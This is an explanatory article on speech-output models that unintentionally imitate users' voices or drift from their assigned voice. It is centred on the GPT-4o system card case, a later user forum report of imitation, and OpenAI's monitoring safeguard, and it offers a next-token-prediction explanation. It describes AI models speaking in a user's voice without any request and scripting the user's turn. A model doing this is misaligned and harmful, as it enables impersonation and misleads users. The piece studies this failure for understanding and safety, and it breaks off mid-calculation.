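# Unintended imitation of users' voices and speaker drift in speech-output models

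## How a speech model produces a voice

A speech-output model takes in speech and produces speech, mostly with one neural network trained end to end. The developer assigns it a voice to use throughout a conversation. However, its output can come to resemble the user's voice without anyone asking for it (user-voice imitation), or move gradually from the assigned voice towards any other voice (speaker drift). OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), a safety document, reports rare instances of user-voice imitation during testing of the model.

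In older systems, a computer's voice was more or less a setting, like the font of a letter. Neither failure makes much sense to someone who pictures all computer voices that way.

### Chained and end-to-end systems

The older design chains three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Only text passes between the programs, so the emotion, melody and pace of the user's speech cannot influence the language model, as *TASTE2* (2026) notes in its review of such systems. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024), a paper on an open speech-output model from the research lab Kyutai, reports that accent and background sounds are also lost, and that delays along the chain add up to several seconds.

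However, this bottleneck protects against unintended imitation of the user's voice. The synthesiser receives the text and a voice to read it in, but no audio from the user, so it cannot copy the user's voice unless someone deliberately supplies a recording of the user as the voice to use.

An end-to-end model lacks that barrier. OpenAI says that GPT-4o uses one network to process all inputs and outputs, including audio. The model's context, which is the earlier material the network uses to compute what comes next, includes both the user's speech and the model's own. Anything in the context can affect the output, which allows the model to respond to a worried tone but also allows the sound of the user's voice to affect the sound of the reply.

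OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* still lists the chain as the option to pick for control over each stage, alongside a single voice model and a newer system, GPT-Live.

Speech-output models also differ in their timing. A turn-taking, or half-duplex, model alternates between listening and speaking, whereas a full-duplex model does both at once. Moshi, for instance, takes in the user's audio continuously while generating its own speech or silence, and it keeps the two sides in separate streams. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported in July that GPT-Live-1, a full-duplex model, was arriving in ChatGPT. OpenAI says the voice model in GPT-Live can consult a separate text model on harder questions, but the user's audio still streams directly into the voice model.

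### Turning sound into audio tokens

Language models predict tokens, which are items from a fixed list. Written text is easy to split into tokens, but sound is not, because a recording at 16,000 samples a second is a stream of numbers with no natural boundaries.

A neural codec does the conversion. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual three parts. An encoder compresses each short stretch of sound into a vector (a list of numbers). A quantiser finds the closest entry in a fixed table, called the codebook, and passes on only that entry's position. These positions are the audio tokens. A decoder turns the entries back into sound. Engineers train the parts together so that the output resembles the input.

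One table of manageable size would give a very rough copy, so most codecs use several in a row, a technique called residual vector quantisation. Each table encodes the error left by the previous one, so later codes refine the rough shape carried by the early ones. The same method works on a single number, such as 7.3. If the first table holds 0, 5 and 10, the closest entry is 5, which leaves 2.3. A second table with −2, 0 and 2 contributes 2 and leaves 0.3, and a third with −0.3, 0 and 0.3 removes the rest. The decoder adds 5, 2 and 0.3 to recover 7.3.

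*AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022), an early and influential audio language model, used the codec SoundStream with twelve such tables of 1,024 entries each. SoundStream cuts the sound into 50 frames a second and describes each frame with twelve codes. That makes 600 audio tokens a second, or 1,800 for a three-second clip. A single frame can take about 10³⁶ different values, which is why a vocabulary of only 12,288 entries can capture a particular person's voice in a particular room.

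It also makes for very long sequences. English speech comes to three or four text tokens a second by the estimate of Défossez and colleagues, so SoundStream's version is 150 to 200 times as long as a transcript. Their own codec, Mimi, is much thriftier:

| | SoundStream in AudioLM | Mimi in Moshi |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 50 | 12.5 |
| Codes per frame | 12 | 8 |
| Entries per codebook | 1,024 | 2,048 |
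| Audio tokens per second | 600 | 100 |
| Audio tokens in a three-second clip | 1,800 | 300 |

Some speech-output models work differently. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists designs that feed the network continuous vectors, and one, SALMONN-omni, that uses no codec. OpenAI calls GPT-4o autoregressive, meaning that it generates its output piece by piece from what came before, but has not published how the model encodes sound. The idea that GPT-4o uses audio tokens is therefore an inference from open models.

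### Semantic and acoustic tokens

Codec tokens alone are a poor basis for language. When Borsos and colleagues trained a model only on these tokens, it continued a recording in the right voice, but the content was close to babbling. According to *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025), a codec has to reproduce everything in the signal, so its tokens capture the speaker's identity and the background noise along with the words. Codec tokens are acoustic tokens, meaning they mainly carry how speech sounds, including who is speaking.

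Semantic tokens mainly carry what is said. AudioLM gets them from w2v-BERT, a network trained to fill in masked stretches of recorded speech. The researchers sorted the network's internal states into 1,024 clusters and used the cluster numbers as tokens, producing 25 tokens per second of audio.

One test measures how well each kind of token distinguishes near-identical syllables, such as whether one person's "bit" is closer to another person's "bit" or to that other person's "bet". At the same data rate, acoustic tokens gave the wrong answer 26.6 per cent of the time and semantic tokens 6.2 per cent. Acoustic tokens were better for rebuilding the original sound, scoring 3.9 on an automatic scale of audio quality, compared with 1.4 for semantic tokens. AudioLM uses both kinds because each is better at one of these tasks.

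The speaker's identity is also unevenly spread across the acoustic tokens. In SoundStream, the codes from the first few tables carry the speaker's identity and the recording conditions, and the later codes add fine detail. AudioLM generates the first four codes of each frame in one stage and the other eight in a later one, so the voice is largely fixed before the later stage begins.

Semantic tokens can retain traces of the speaker. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of extracting tokens from the same speech network, wav2vec 2.0. Tokens from its built-in quantiser kept much of the speaker's identity, while clusters of its deeper internal states kept far less. Borsos and colleagues reported that semantic tokens also seemed to carry most of the rhythm and intonation, which help listeners recognise a person. How much of a user's manner of speaking the tokens carry therefore depends on which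 network they come from, and which layer.

Mimi combines semantic and acoustic tokens in one codec. Its designers trained the first of its eight codes to match the output of WavLM, another speech network, which makes that code semantic, while the other seven carry acoustic detail. Other systems generate only semantic tokens, and a separate program turns them into sound, taking the voice from a reference recording. This arrangement partly resembles the old chain.

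### Generating speech one token at a time

With sound in this form, generating speech is the same task as generating text. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the tokens in order, the model represents the probability of a whole sequence of n tokens as a product:

p(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ) = p(h₁) × p(h₂ | h₁) × p(h₃ | h₁, h₂) × … × p(hₙ | h₁, …, hₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that it assigns a high probability to the token that came next in the recordings. To generate speech, the network assigns a probability to every entry in the codebook. The software then draws one entry at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process for the next token.

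The model usually doesn't draw tokens exactly in proportion to their probabilities. Borsos and colleagues used a "temperature" between 0.6 and 0.8, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely to be drawn. An unlikely token can still be drawn, and it then becomes part of the context for every token after it.

The acoustic tokens determine the voice when the decoder turns them into sound, and the model picks those tokens based on what would plausibly follow the audio so far. The formula has no variable for the speaker, and no separate component keeps the assigned voice constant.

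Models predict tokens in different orders. AudioLM produces all the semantic tokens first and then the acoustic ones, which works for continuing a recording but not for live conversation. Moshi predicts one 80-millisecond frame at a time. A large network condenses all earlier frames into one vector, and a small network uses that vector to predict the current frame's tokens in sequence, starting with a text token for the words Moshi is speaking, then the semantic code, then the acoustic codes. The acoustic codes lag a step or two behind because this makes the speech more stable. The user's tokens come from the microphone, so the software does not sample them, but the large network still takes them as input.

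### Voice prompts

If no component of the model stores the voice, a developer who wants a particular one has to supply it in the context, usually with a voice prompt, which is a short recording of the voice to use. Often that voice was not in the training data, so the recording is the model's only example of it. Researchers call this a zero-shot voice.

*PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-duplex model that NVIDIA built on Moshi. Like Moshi, it has one channel for the user's audio, one for its own audio and one for its own text. Before the conversation starts, the software places a sample of the desired voice on the model's audio channel and fills the text channel with padding. It then places a written description of the model's role on the text channel and leaves the model's audio channel silent. The user's channel carries a steady 440 Hz tone throughout this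 prompt, and special markers separate the prompt from the dialogue. When the dialogue begins, the context looks as though the model had already been speaking in the desired voice, so the most likely continuation is speech in that voice.

*DyaPlex* (2026), which uses PersonaPlex's method, describes such a prompt as about ten seconds of clean speech, converted to tokens in advance with all eight of Mimi's codebooks. At 100 tokens a second, the prompt is about 1,000 tokens long.

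GPT-4o uses a similar method. OpenAI says it trained the model to use a voice sample in the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation, as its base voice. The product allows only preset voices, which OpenAI created with voice actors.

A voice prompt gives much weaker control over a model's voice than a setting would, because the prompt and the user's speech are both audio in the context. The network has to use position, channel and its training to distinguish the voice it should produce from the user's.

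### Speaker embeddings and speaker similarity

To study any of this, researchers need a number for how alike two voices are. They get it from a different kind of network, one that turns a recording into a speaker embedding: a list of numbers that summarises the voice, computed so that recordings of the same person lie close together whatever the person is saying. Speaker similarity is the cosine between two such lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite:

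similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this invented example uses three. The voice prompt has the embedding (2, 1, 2), and the user's voice has (1, 2, −2). Early in the conversation, the model gives a reply with the embedding (2, 2, 1). Each embedding has magnitude 3, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of their products divided by 9. For the reply and the prompt, the sum is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, which gives a similarity of 0.89. For the reply and the user, it is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4, which gives 0.44. A later reply has the embedding (2, 2, −1), also of magnitude 3. Its similarity is 0.44 to the prompt and 0.89 to the user, so the model is now speaking in something like the user's voice. If similarity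 to the prompt had fallen but similarity to the user had not risen, the model would have drifted to some third voice. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the reply with the user's voice as well as the prompt.

Voice similarity scores need careful interpretation. Roy and colleagues used an embedding network called WavLM-TDNN to compare PersonaPlex's speech with its voice prompts, and measured a similarity of 0.57. Four other systems, which spoke in fixed voices of their own, scored between 0.00 and 0.10 against the same prompts, so 0.57 is a clear sign that the prompt works. Guo and colleagues used another network, Resemblyzer, to check how well various tokenisers let them re-create a recording in a different person's voice, and measured similarities from 0.64 to 0.88. PersonaPlex's score is below that range, but the two studies used different networks and tasks, so these figures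 don't show which system made the better copy.

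## What GPT-4o did, and how imitation, drift and cloning differ

The best-known case of user-voice imitation is a short audio clip in the web version of the GPT-4o system card. While talking with a tester, the model shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice that OpenAI calls "similar sounding" to the tester's. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature, now I'm terrified* described the model as switching mid-answer from a male voice to an imitation of the user.

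The card gives no speaker similarity score for the clip, so the likeness can only be judged by ear. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *ChatGPT unexpectedly began speaking in a user’s cloned voice during testing*, one listener at first heard only the usual voice with a shout added. The listener thought the voice after the "No!" was the tester still talking, until other posters pointed to OpenAI's caption. This mistake is weak evidence that the copy was good.

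### What OpenAI published about the case

The tester was a red teamer, someone who looks for a model's faults before release. More than 100 outside red teamers, speaking 45 languages between them, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, in four phases:

| Phase | Testers | Version of the model | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Early versions, still in development | Single exchanges |
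| 2 | 30 | Versions with early safety measures | Single and longer exchanges |
| 3 | 65 | Later versions with improved safety measures | Longer exchanges |
| 4 | 65 | Final candidates, in ChatGPT's iPhone app | Longer exchanges in real time |

OpenAI does not say which phase produced the clip. The clip would be much less worrying if it came from an early version with hardly any safety training than if it came from a final candidate running in the phone app. OpenAI also does not say what came before the clip in the conversation or what set off the outburst.

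OpenAI also didn't say how many "rare instances" there were or how many conversations they came from, so no rate can be calculated. If a service carried a million voice conversations a day, people would call a failure rare whether it happened in one conversation out of 10,000, which is 100 times a day, or in one out of a million, which is once a day.

For most of the automatic tests in the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI scored only the words of the reply, so these tests could not have measured how often the model spoke in an unexpected voice. OpenAI converted existing written questions into speech with its own synthesiser, Voice Engine, and played them to GPT-4o. It acknowledged that transcripts do not reveal an unexpected voice, and that synthetic questions may miss background noise and people talking over each other. It scored the sound itself only where a test required it, as in its tests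 of voice generation.

As of August 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model". The company relied on a separate program to end the conversation if the voice changed.

Several commentators missed that distinction. The blogger Simon Willison called the imitation a "now fixed" bug on the day the card came out. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4o model emulates the user’s voice in a noisy background* reported that the issue no longer affected the model, alongside a spokesman's statement that OpenAI had added a "system-level mitigation". Such a mitigation can leave the model itself unchanged. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* did include OpenAI's admission.

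Much of the other coverage focused on how eerie the clip was. In *ChatGPT Went Rogue, Spoke In People’s Voices Without Their Permission*, Tangermann quoted the data scientist Max Woolf's joke that OpenAI had leaked the plot of the next season of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong.

### Whether OpenAI blamed background noise

The press told many readers that noise had caused the imitation. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* stated as fact that a noisy input had triggered it, and Windows Central attributed that explanation to OpenAI. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) was more tentative, writing that the outburst "seems to be related" to noise, but named no source. heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* reported that OpenAI had given no reason for the published case, and that the technology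 site Ars Technica suspected noise.

In a footnote to the web version of the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI links "some instances" of unintended voice imitation to short, often inaudible messages from the user. It says users often produce these in noisy places, such as in a car with the phone in hands-free mode, or when they need to cough. It adds that live audio involves more turns than a text chat and that the turns are more often cut off or malformed.

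The footnote supports a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. OpenAI links imitation to very short or inaudible messages, which can come from noise but also from a cough in a silent room. It reports only a correlation, and doesn't say what share of the instances involved such messages or whether the published clip was one of those instances.

The PDF of the card has no such footnote. Both versions are dated 8 August 2024, but they also differ on other details, for example on whether METR, an outside evaluator, ran 77 tasks or 86. OpenAI evidently revised the text at some point, so a journalist who worked from the PDF would have found no explanation of the imitation. The PDF does mention separately that background noise, echoes and poor sound seemed to weaken the model's safety behaviour in general, and some reporters may have connected this to the imitation.

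Tangermann and heise online compared the effect of noise to prompt injection, in which text or sound in a model's input acts as an instruction the developer never gave. Prompt injection usually involves an attacker, but OpenAI lists this failure among situations with no attacker. The next section discusses why stray audio would lead the model to produce the user's voice, which depends on how the model predicts sound.

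### Three questions that separate the failures

OpenAI classifies the incident as "unauthorized voice generation", a category that also covers a fraudster who uploads a recording of someone and asks for a speech in that person's voice. One category is enough for a program that blocks unapproved voices, but it combines imitation that a user requested with the imitation in the clip, which no one requested.

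Three questions separate the cases better: whose voice comes out, whether anyone asked for it, and whether the change is sudden or gradual.

| | Whose voice results | Did anyone ask for it? | Sudden or gradual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-voice imitation | The user's, or one close to it | No | Either |
| Speaker drift | Any voice other than the assigned one | No | Gradual |
| Jump to another preset | Another voice on the developer's approved list | No | Sudden |
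| Voice cloning | A particular person's, from a sample | Yes | Neither; the voice is the intended one |

By these tests, the GPT-4o clip is an example of user-voice imitation, because the voice was close to the tester's, OpenAI calls the change unintentional, and it happened within a sentence. The clip isn't evidence of speaker drift, and OpenAI doesn't describe any gradual change of voice in the system card.

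The categories can overlap. If a model's voice moves towards the user's over twenty replies, that is both speaker drift and user-voice imitation, whereas moving towards a stranger's voice is only drift. A model might also jump to a voice that is neither the user's nor on the approved list. This has no settled name, but a program that checks for the preset voice should treat it like any other departure from that voice.

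Distinguishing a sudden voice change from gradual drift takes more than two measurements. In an invented example, four consecutive replies have speaker similarities to the voice prompt of 0.90, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.35, so the voice changed suddenly in the fourth reply. In a second invented conversation, scores of 0.90, 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66 suggest drift, and a listener might be unable to say when the voice stopped being the right one. Someone who compared only the first and last replies would see a fall in both conversations but couldn't tell which was sudden. Scores also vary a little between recordings of the same speaker, so a small dip in a single reply is weak evidence that the voice has changed.

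"Asked" means that the user or the developer requested that particular voice, whether or not its owner gave permission. If a fraudster requests someone's voice and the model produces it, the result is therefore voice cloning.

On this definition, ChatGPT's ordinary voice is a product of cloning, or something very close to it. OpenAI says that voice generation includes creating voices from a short audio sample, and that it uses this ability to give ChatGPT its voices. Imitating a user's voice therefore appears to draw on the same ability as the product's normal operation. Normally the model follows the sample that OpenAI chose, but in the clip it followed, or seemed to follow, the user's voice.

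### Hard cases

A reply might keep its assigned voice but take on the user's accent or pace. People do this to each other in conversation, and a developer might want a model to slow down for a slow speaker. It therefore makes sense to reserve the term user-voice imitation for replies that a listener could mistake for the user, or whose speaker embedding is closer to the user's than the assigned voice's was. A model can also get an accent wrong without copying the user. GPT-4o's testers sometimes heard it speak languages other than English in a non-native accent, which OpenAI lists as a separate limitation.

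The boundary is still unclear. A reply with the preset voice's timbre but the user's whole manner of speaking might unsettle the user while barely changing the speaker similarity score, so a study that reports only that score would miss the imitation.

A user may also happen to sound like the preset. In the previous section's example, the voice prompt was (2, 1, 2) and all the embeddings had magnitude 3. A new user with the embedding (2, 2, 1) would have a similarity to the prompt of (4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0.89. A reply in exactly the assigned voice would then score 0.89 against this user, even though the model had copied nothing. The same score indicated imitation in the earlier example because that user's similarity to the prompt was 0.

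The sensible measure is therefore the rise in similarity to the user above the level that the assigned voice already had:

rise = similarity(reply, user) − similarity(prompt, user)

The rise was 0.89 − 0 = 0.89 for the earlier user and is 0.89 − 0.89 = 0 for the new one. Even if the model copied the new user perfectly, the rise would be only 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, and the reply would still score 0.89 against the voice prompt. So imitation of a user who sounds like the preset is hard to detect, and few people would notice it for the same reason.

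A user who asks for a story about a giant has arguably asked for a giant's voice too, so a growl that ends with the giant's lines is neither drift nor imitation. If the growl continues after the story ends, the voice has changed without a request, though suddenly rather than by drift. If the model speaks the giant's lines in the user's own voice, that is user-voice imitation, because the user didn't ask it to use their voice for the character. A developer may draw the line elsewhere. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to use only its preset voices, so a giant that no longer sounded like the chosen preset would break the rule even if the user liked it.

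Finally, a user may ask the model to imitate them. This is voice cloning, presumably with the speaker's consent. If the product is limited to preset voices, complying would still be a safeguard failure, but it would not be user-voice imitation as defined here. However, the voice reaching the microphone might be a recording of someone else, in which case the person asking isn't the person being copied. The model might also continue imitating the user for longer than requested. If the user asks for one sentence in their own voice and the model keeps using that voice for the next five minutes, everything after that sentence is unrequested imitation.

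### Reports from ordinary users

Since OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card, ChatGPT users have also reported hearing it imitate their voices. Their reports are much weaker evidence than OpenAI's admission, and some are stronger than others.

The most detailed account comes from a user, Frederik, in the forum thread about the clip. He had two ChatGPT voice sessions talk to each other to solve a problem. The rule was that he would announce himself with "Here is Frederik" and the models would announce themselves as ChatGPT. After a few rounds, one of them said "Here is Frederik again" and praised a good point, in what he describes as exactly his voice. He had chosen a female preset, so a chance likeness between him and the preset is unlikely. He says ChatGPT's safeguards blocked the response directly afterwards.

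The block fits OpenAI's description of its safeguard, but another poster had already copied that description into the same thread, so the match adds little support to Frederik's account. He mentions no recording. His setup was also unusual because he had given the models a script in which a turn by "Frederik" could plausibly come next. He had asked for a conversation with labelled speakers but never for his own voice, so if the account is accurate, it counts as user-voice imitation.

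Another poster in the thread said they had asked the model about Python. It spoke the written answer, kept talking, and then replied to itself in a strange version of the user's voice, with the user's inflection. A badly distorted word and a short tune followed. The poster offered to share a recording they claimed to have, which makes this account easier to check than Frederik's. If the extra speech was missing from the written answer, nobody could count such incidents from transcripts alone.

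A separate thread, *Advanced voice mode cloned my voice and replied to itself as me*, opens with a user who also claims to have a recording, with the imitation a minute and a half in. The user recalls reading about OpenAI's tests "some months ago", which places the event well after the feature's launch. A second person adds, in one line, that ChatGPT had said something back in their voice that they had never said. If true, this rules out the obvious innocent explanation, that the app was simply echoing the user's own speech. But one line from an anonymous poster is very weak evidence.

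None of these accounts includes an independent check or a measured comparison of the voices, and none identifies the model version. OpenAI's clip and statement are the strongest evidence, and they are solid evidence that GPT-4o could imitate a user's voice. The two accounts with claimed recordings are suggestive, and the others are anecdotes. Together, the accounts make it plausible that imitation sometimes reached the public despite the safeguard, but they don't show how often. They all concern ChatGPT, so they can't be used to compare it with other companies' models.

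In most of the users' stories, the model took over the user's side of the conversation, supplying both the user's words and the user's voice. OpenAI's caption is unclear on this point. Either mistake could happen without the other: a model could write the user's next line but read it in the assigned voice, or give its own answer in the user's voice. The two mistakes seem to occur together, which is a clue to the cause.

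### The model behind ChatGPT's voice since July 2026

ChatGPT's voice mode kept using a model of GPT-4o's generation for nearly two years after the card. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT-Live*, described the outgoing voice mode as based on a "GPT-4o era model". On 8 July 2026 OpenAI made GPT-Live-1 the default for paying users and GPT-Live-1 mini the default for everyone else. Thurrott (2026) reported that the older turn-taking models remained available on phones for conversations with video or screen sharing. In September OpenAI opened the new model to outside developers, as it announced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026).

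OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document for the new models, covers voices in much less detail. Under red teaming, OpenAI lists voice cloning and impersonation among areas that were "policy-compliant by default". The card includes no figure for unintended imitation and no statement that OpenAI has fixed the weakness it admitted in 2024.

"Compliant by default" could be good news because the red teamers worked without the surrounding safeguards, so the phrase describes the model itself. In 2024, the reassurance rested on a program that monitored the model's output. But OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts the red teamers made or what they tried. A natural way to test for cloning is to ask the model to copy a voice and see whether it refuses. The imitation in the GPT-4o clip was unrequested, however, and a model that refuses every such request could still slip into the user's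 voice after a cough.

The main evaluations in the new card address other dangers, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. For one set, OpenAI used real recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and chose ones that would be difficult for the older models. It transcribed the audio, then judged the new model's responses for safety. Real recordings improve on synthetic questions because they can include the coughs and car noise that Voice Engine left out. However, the results only measure whether what the model said was safe, not whose voice it used.

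What OpenAI learned from GPT-4o is harder to apply to full-duplex models such as GPT-Live-1. The one clue OpenAI published was that imitation coincided with very short, often inaudible user turns. A full-duplex model doesn't have to treat a cough as a turn that needs an answer, which might remove the old trigger. But it also receives the user's audio while it is speaking, and it makes small listening sounds such as "mhmm", which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* presents as an attraction. Sounds that short give a listener or a speaker embedding very little information for identifying the voice.

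## Why predicting the next piece of audio can continue the user's voice

A speech-output model learns by predicting how recordings continue, and most recordings continue in the same voice. The usual explanation for user-voice imitation rests mainly on this. OpenAI has not published an analysis of what caused the cases it saw, so the explanation is inferred from how such models generally work and from experiments on models whose makers have described them in detail.

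The argument has four premises:

1. Audio tokens carry the speaker's identity as well as the words.
2. Speakers seldom change in the middle of an utterance, so training rewards a model for keeping the voice it has just received.
3. In a conversation, the context includes the user's voice.
4. Later training changes which voice the model usually picks, but leaves it able to produce others.

If all four claims are true, the model can produce the user's voice whenever the context makes the user a plausible next speaker. This can happen without an attacker or a bug in the ordinary sense. End-to-end models include the user's voice in the context by design. The claim about later training is the least certain of the four, because it depends on details that companies mostly do not disclose.

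### Audio tokens carry the speaker's identity

Borsos and colleagues tested which of AudioLM's tokens encode the speaker's identity. They trained a separate classifier to recognise 291 people from their speech. It identified the speaker correctly in every recording they had converted to SoundStream tokens and back, so those tokens preserve the information the classifier uses to recognise speakers.

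The researchers then kept only the semantic tokens of each recording and had AudioLM generate new acoustic tokens to go with them. Most of the words were preserved, with a speech recogniser getting 6.0 per cent of them wrong, compared with 2.5 per cent for the original recordings. But the voices usually changed. The classifier identified the original speaker in only 3.2 per cent of the outputs, and repeated runs from the same semantic tokens produced a wide variety of speakers and recording conditions.

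A random guess among 291 people would be right 0.3 per cent of the time. An accuracy of 3.2 per cent is about ten times better than chance but still low, so AudioLM's semantic tokens retain only a trace of the speaker.

Other tokenisers vary widely in how much of the voice they keep. *MiMo-Audio* (2025), a paper on an open speech-output model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares several by encoding and decoding recordings, then measuring speaker similarity to the originals with the same embedding network. On English speech, Xiaomi's tokeniser scored 0.85 and Mimi scored 0.74. The GLM-4-Voice tokeniser, which derives its tokens from a speech-recognition network, scored 0.12. A model that received the user's speech only through tokens like GLM-4-Voice's would have very little of the user's voice to copy.

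Many speech-output systems, though not every possible one, receive input that contains some trace of the user's voice. GPT-4o's imitation of a tester's voice is evidence that its input did, since the model could hardly have copied the voice otherwise.

### Training rewards keeping the same voice

Suppose two people talk in ten-second turns, and a codec divides the audio into 12.5 frames a second, as Mimi does. Each turn has 125 frames, and the voice changes at only one of them. A model that always predicted the same voice as before would be right about the voice 99.2 per cent of the time. Because training penalises a model for assigning a low probability to what came next, it strongly favours keeping the same voice. This effect is stronger with audiobooks, such as the 60,000 hours used to train AudioLM, because one reader may continue for hours.

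Borsos and colleagues gave AudioLM three-second speech prompts from speakers who were not in its training data and had it generate the next seven seconds, three times for each prompt. A speaker classifier identified the prompt's speaker from the generated audio alone 92.6 per cent of the time.

The main difference from the test that scored 3.2 per cent is that AudioLM now also had the prompt's acoustic tokens. It didn't need many, as the codes that determine the voice total only 600 tokens over three seconds.

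The classifier that scored 92.6 per cent had to pick one of 291 names, so a correct answer means that the continuation sounded more like that person than like any of the other 290, not that it was a perfect copy. In a harder test, ten people heard ten-second clips in which the first three seconds were always real, and judged whether the rest was real too. They were right in 51.2 per cent of 1,000 judgments, which is statistically no better than chance. They were judging the speech as a whole and not only the voice, but a change of speaker after three seconds would have been an obvious clue.

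The researchers made AudioLM's prompts by cutting recordings off after three seconds, often mid-sentence. The right way to finish those sentences was in the same person's voice. When a GPT-4o user's turn breaks off halfway, as OpenAI says often happens in live conversation, the audio is a lot like one of those prompts.

Keeping a voice doesn't even require a model to make sense of the words, since the version of AudioLM that babbled kept it too.

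*MiMo-Audio* reports the same ability in a much larger and more recent model. Xiaomi trained it on more than 100 million hours of audio, over 1,600 times as much as AudioLM. Before any training as an assistant, the model could continue a short clip of stand-up comedy, a lecture or a poetry reading and keep the speaker's identity and timbre, the rhythm, and background sounds such as applause. The evidence is a set of demonstration recordings without similarity scores, so it is weaker than AudioLM's classifier results.

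The same model's voice conversion may be stronger evidence. The researchers put 16 pairs of recordings in the context, with speakers A and B saying the same thing in each pair. They then added a new sentence from speaker A, which the model had to repeat in speaker B's voice. Xiaomi says the training data did not include this task. Performance was negligible until the model had trained on about 0.7 trillion tokens, then rose sharply. If that account is right, the ability to pick up a voice from the context and reuse it comes from next-token prediction at a large enough scale, without anyone setting out to build it.

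### What later training changes

After this first phase, developers train the model further on examples of good behaviour, a step called post-training. During this step, OpenAI trained GPT-4o to follow the voice sample in its system message. This should make the model much more likely to answer in that voice, but it's less clear that it prevents the model from answering in any other.

Post-training a model to take its voice from a sample probably wouldn't erase its ability to copy voices from its context, because the model needs that ability to speak in the sample's voice. The training exercises the ability and only changes which part of the context the model copies from.

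The relative amounts of training also suggest, though less strongly, that a model still tends to continue the user's voice after post-training. Xiaomi trained MiMo-Audio on about 7.6 trillion tokens in the first phase. Post-training used 100 billion, or 1.3 per cent as many, and adjusted the main network in smaller steps. It would be surprising if this removed something as basic as continuing a voice, but a small amount of post-training can change a model's behaviour drastically.

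There is little direct evidence. OpenAI admitted that the weakness remained in the model. It also tested its voice-checking program on recordings that included clips in which the model "used a voice from the prompt as part of its completion". OpenAI doesn't define "prompt", which could mean a user's speech or a recording that a tester supplied. Either way, the model used a voice from its context that it wasn't supposed to use.

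Xiaomi lists "timbre discontinuities" among the faults of the post-trained MiMo-Audio. *MiMo-Audio* doesn't report whether the voice moved towards the user's, so this fault supports only the general claim that a model's voice can be unstable after post-training. The cause may also be specific to this model, because Xiaomi synthesised its training conversations with voices drawn at random from a large library. That would teach the model to sound good in many voices without teaching it to keep to one.

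### The objection from dialogue

The argument so far seems too strong. If a model simply kept the last voice in its context, it would answer every question in the user's voice, but GPT-4o did this only rarely.

But models also learn from conversations, where the next voice after a question and a short pause usually belongs to someone else. MiMo-Audio's training data included interviews and podcasts, and *MiMo-Audio* reports that the model can continue a two-person debate, generating speech for both people and keeping each one's viewpoint consistent. A model like that has learned something closer to keeping the same voice until the turn ends and then switching.

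This objection is correct, and it defeats the simple version of the argument, but the model can still go wrong in two ways. First, it has to detect that the user's turn has ended, and if it misses this, it may continue in the user's voice. Second, in a conversation, the person who asked the question speaks again after the reply, in the same voice as before. Dialogue recordings therefore also train a model to produce the first speaker's voice when that person is due to speak, so the model may finish its reply and then generate the user's next turn. A model that is better at continuing a debate should also be better at reproducing the first speaker's voice.

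A turn-taking voice assistant doesn't have to guess whose turn it is, because the software can insert a special marker where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If the marker is always right, the user is never still speaking after it, and post-training can teach the model this.

But ordinary recordings of people talking contain no such markers, so the network learned about the ends of turns from cues in the sound and the words, such as a pause, a falling pitch or a finished sentence. These cues agree with the marker when a user asks a clear question and stops, but conflict with it when the audio breaks off in the middle of a word. Whether the network then replies or continues the user's speech depends on how thoroughly post-training taught it to follow the marker, and probably on how many broken-off turns the post-training examples contained. OpenAI hasn't published either detail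 for GPT-4o.

Models such as Moshi keep the user's and the model's speech in separate streams, so they have no single point where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The argument about turn boundaries therefore applies to them less directly, though the user's voice is still in their context.

### The next speaker as a probability

A formula makes it easier to see how a failure can be rare and yet cluster around coughs and mumbles. Write c for the context and x for the next short segment of sound. The probability that the model assigns to x is then a sum over everyone who might be speaking:

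p(x | c) = Σₛ p(s | c) × p(x | s, c)

Here s is any possible speaker, including the user and the assigned voice. The factor p(s | c) is the probability that this speaker comes next, and p(x | s, c) is the probability that this speaker would produce the sound x.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whether or not the network contains anything like a list of speakers. When the software draws the next tokens at random, it is in effect drawing a speaker too. If p(user | c) is small but not zero, it will occasionally produce the user's voice.

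The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any measurement. Suppose that before taking the end of the user's turn into account, the model gives a probability of 0.1 per cent to the user still speaking. In odds, this is 0.001 / 0.999, or about 0.001. Now the turn ends unclearly, with a word cut short. Suppose that such an ending is 50 times as likely when the user is still speaking as when the user has finished. By Bayes' rule, the odds are multiplied by 50:

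0.001 × 50 = 0.05, and 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 4.8 per cent

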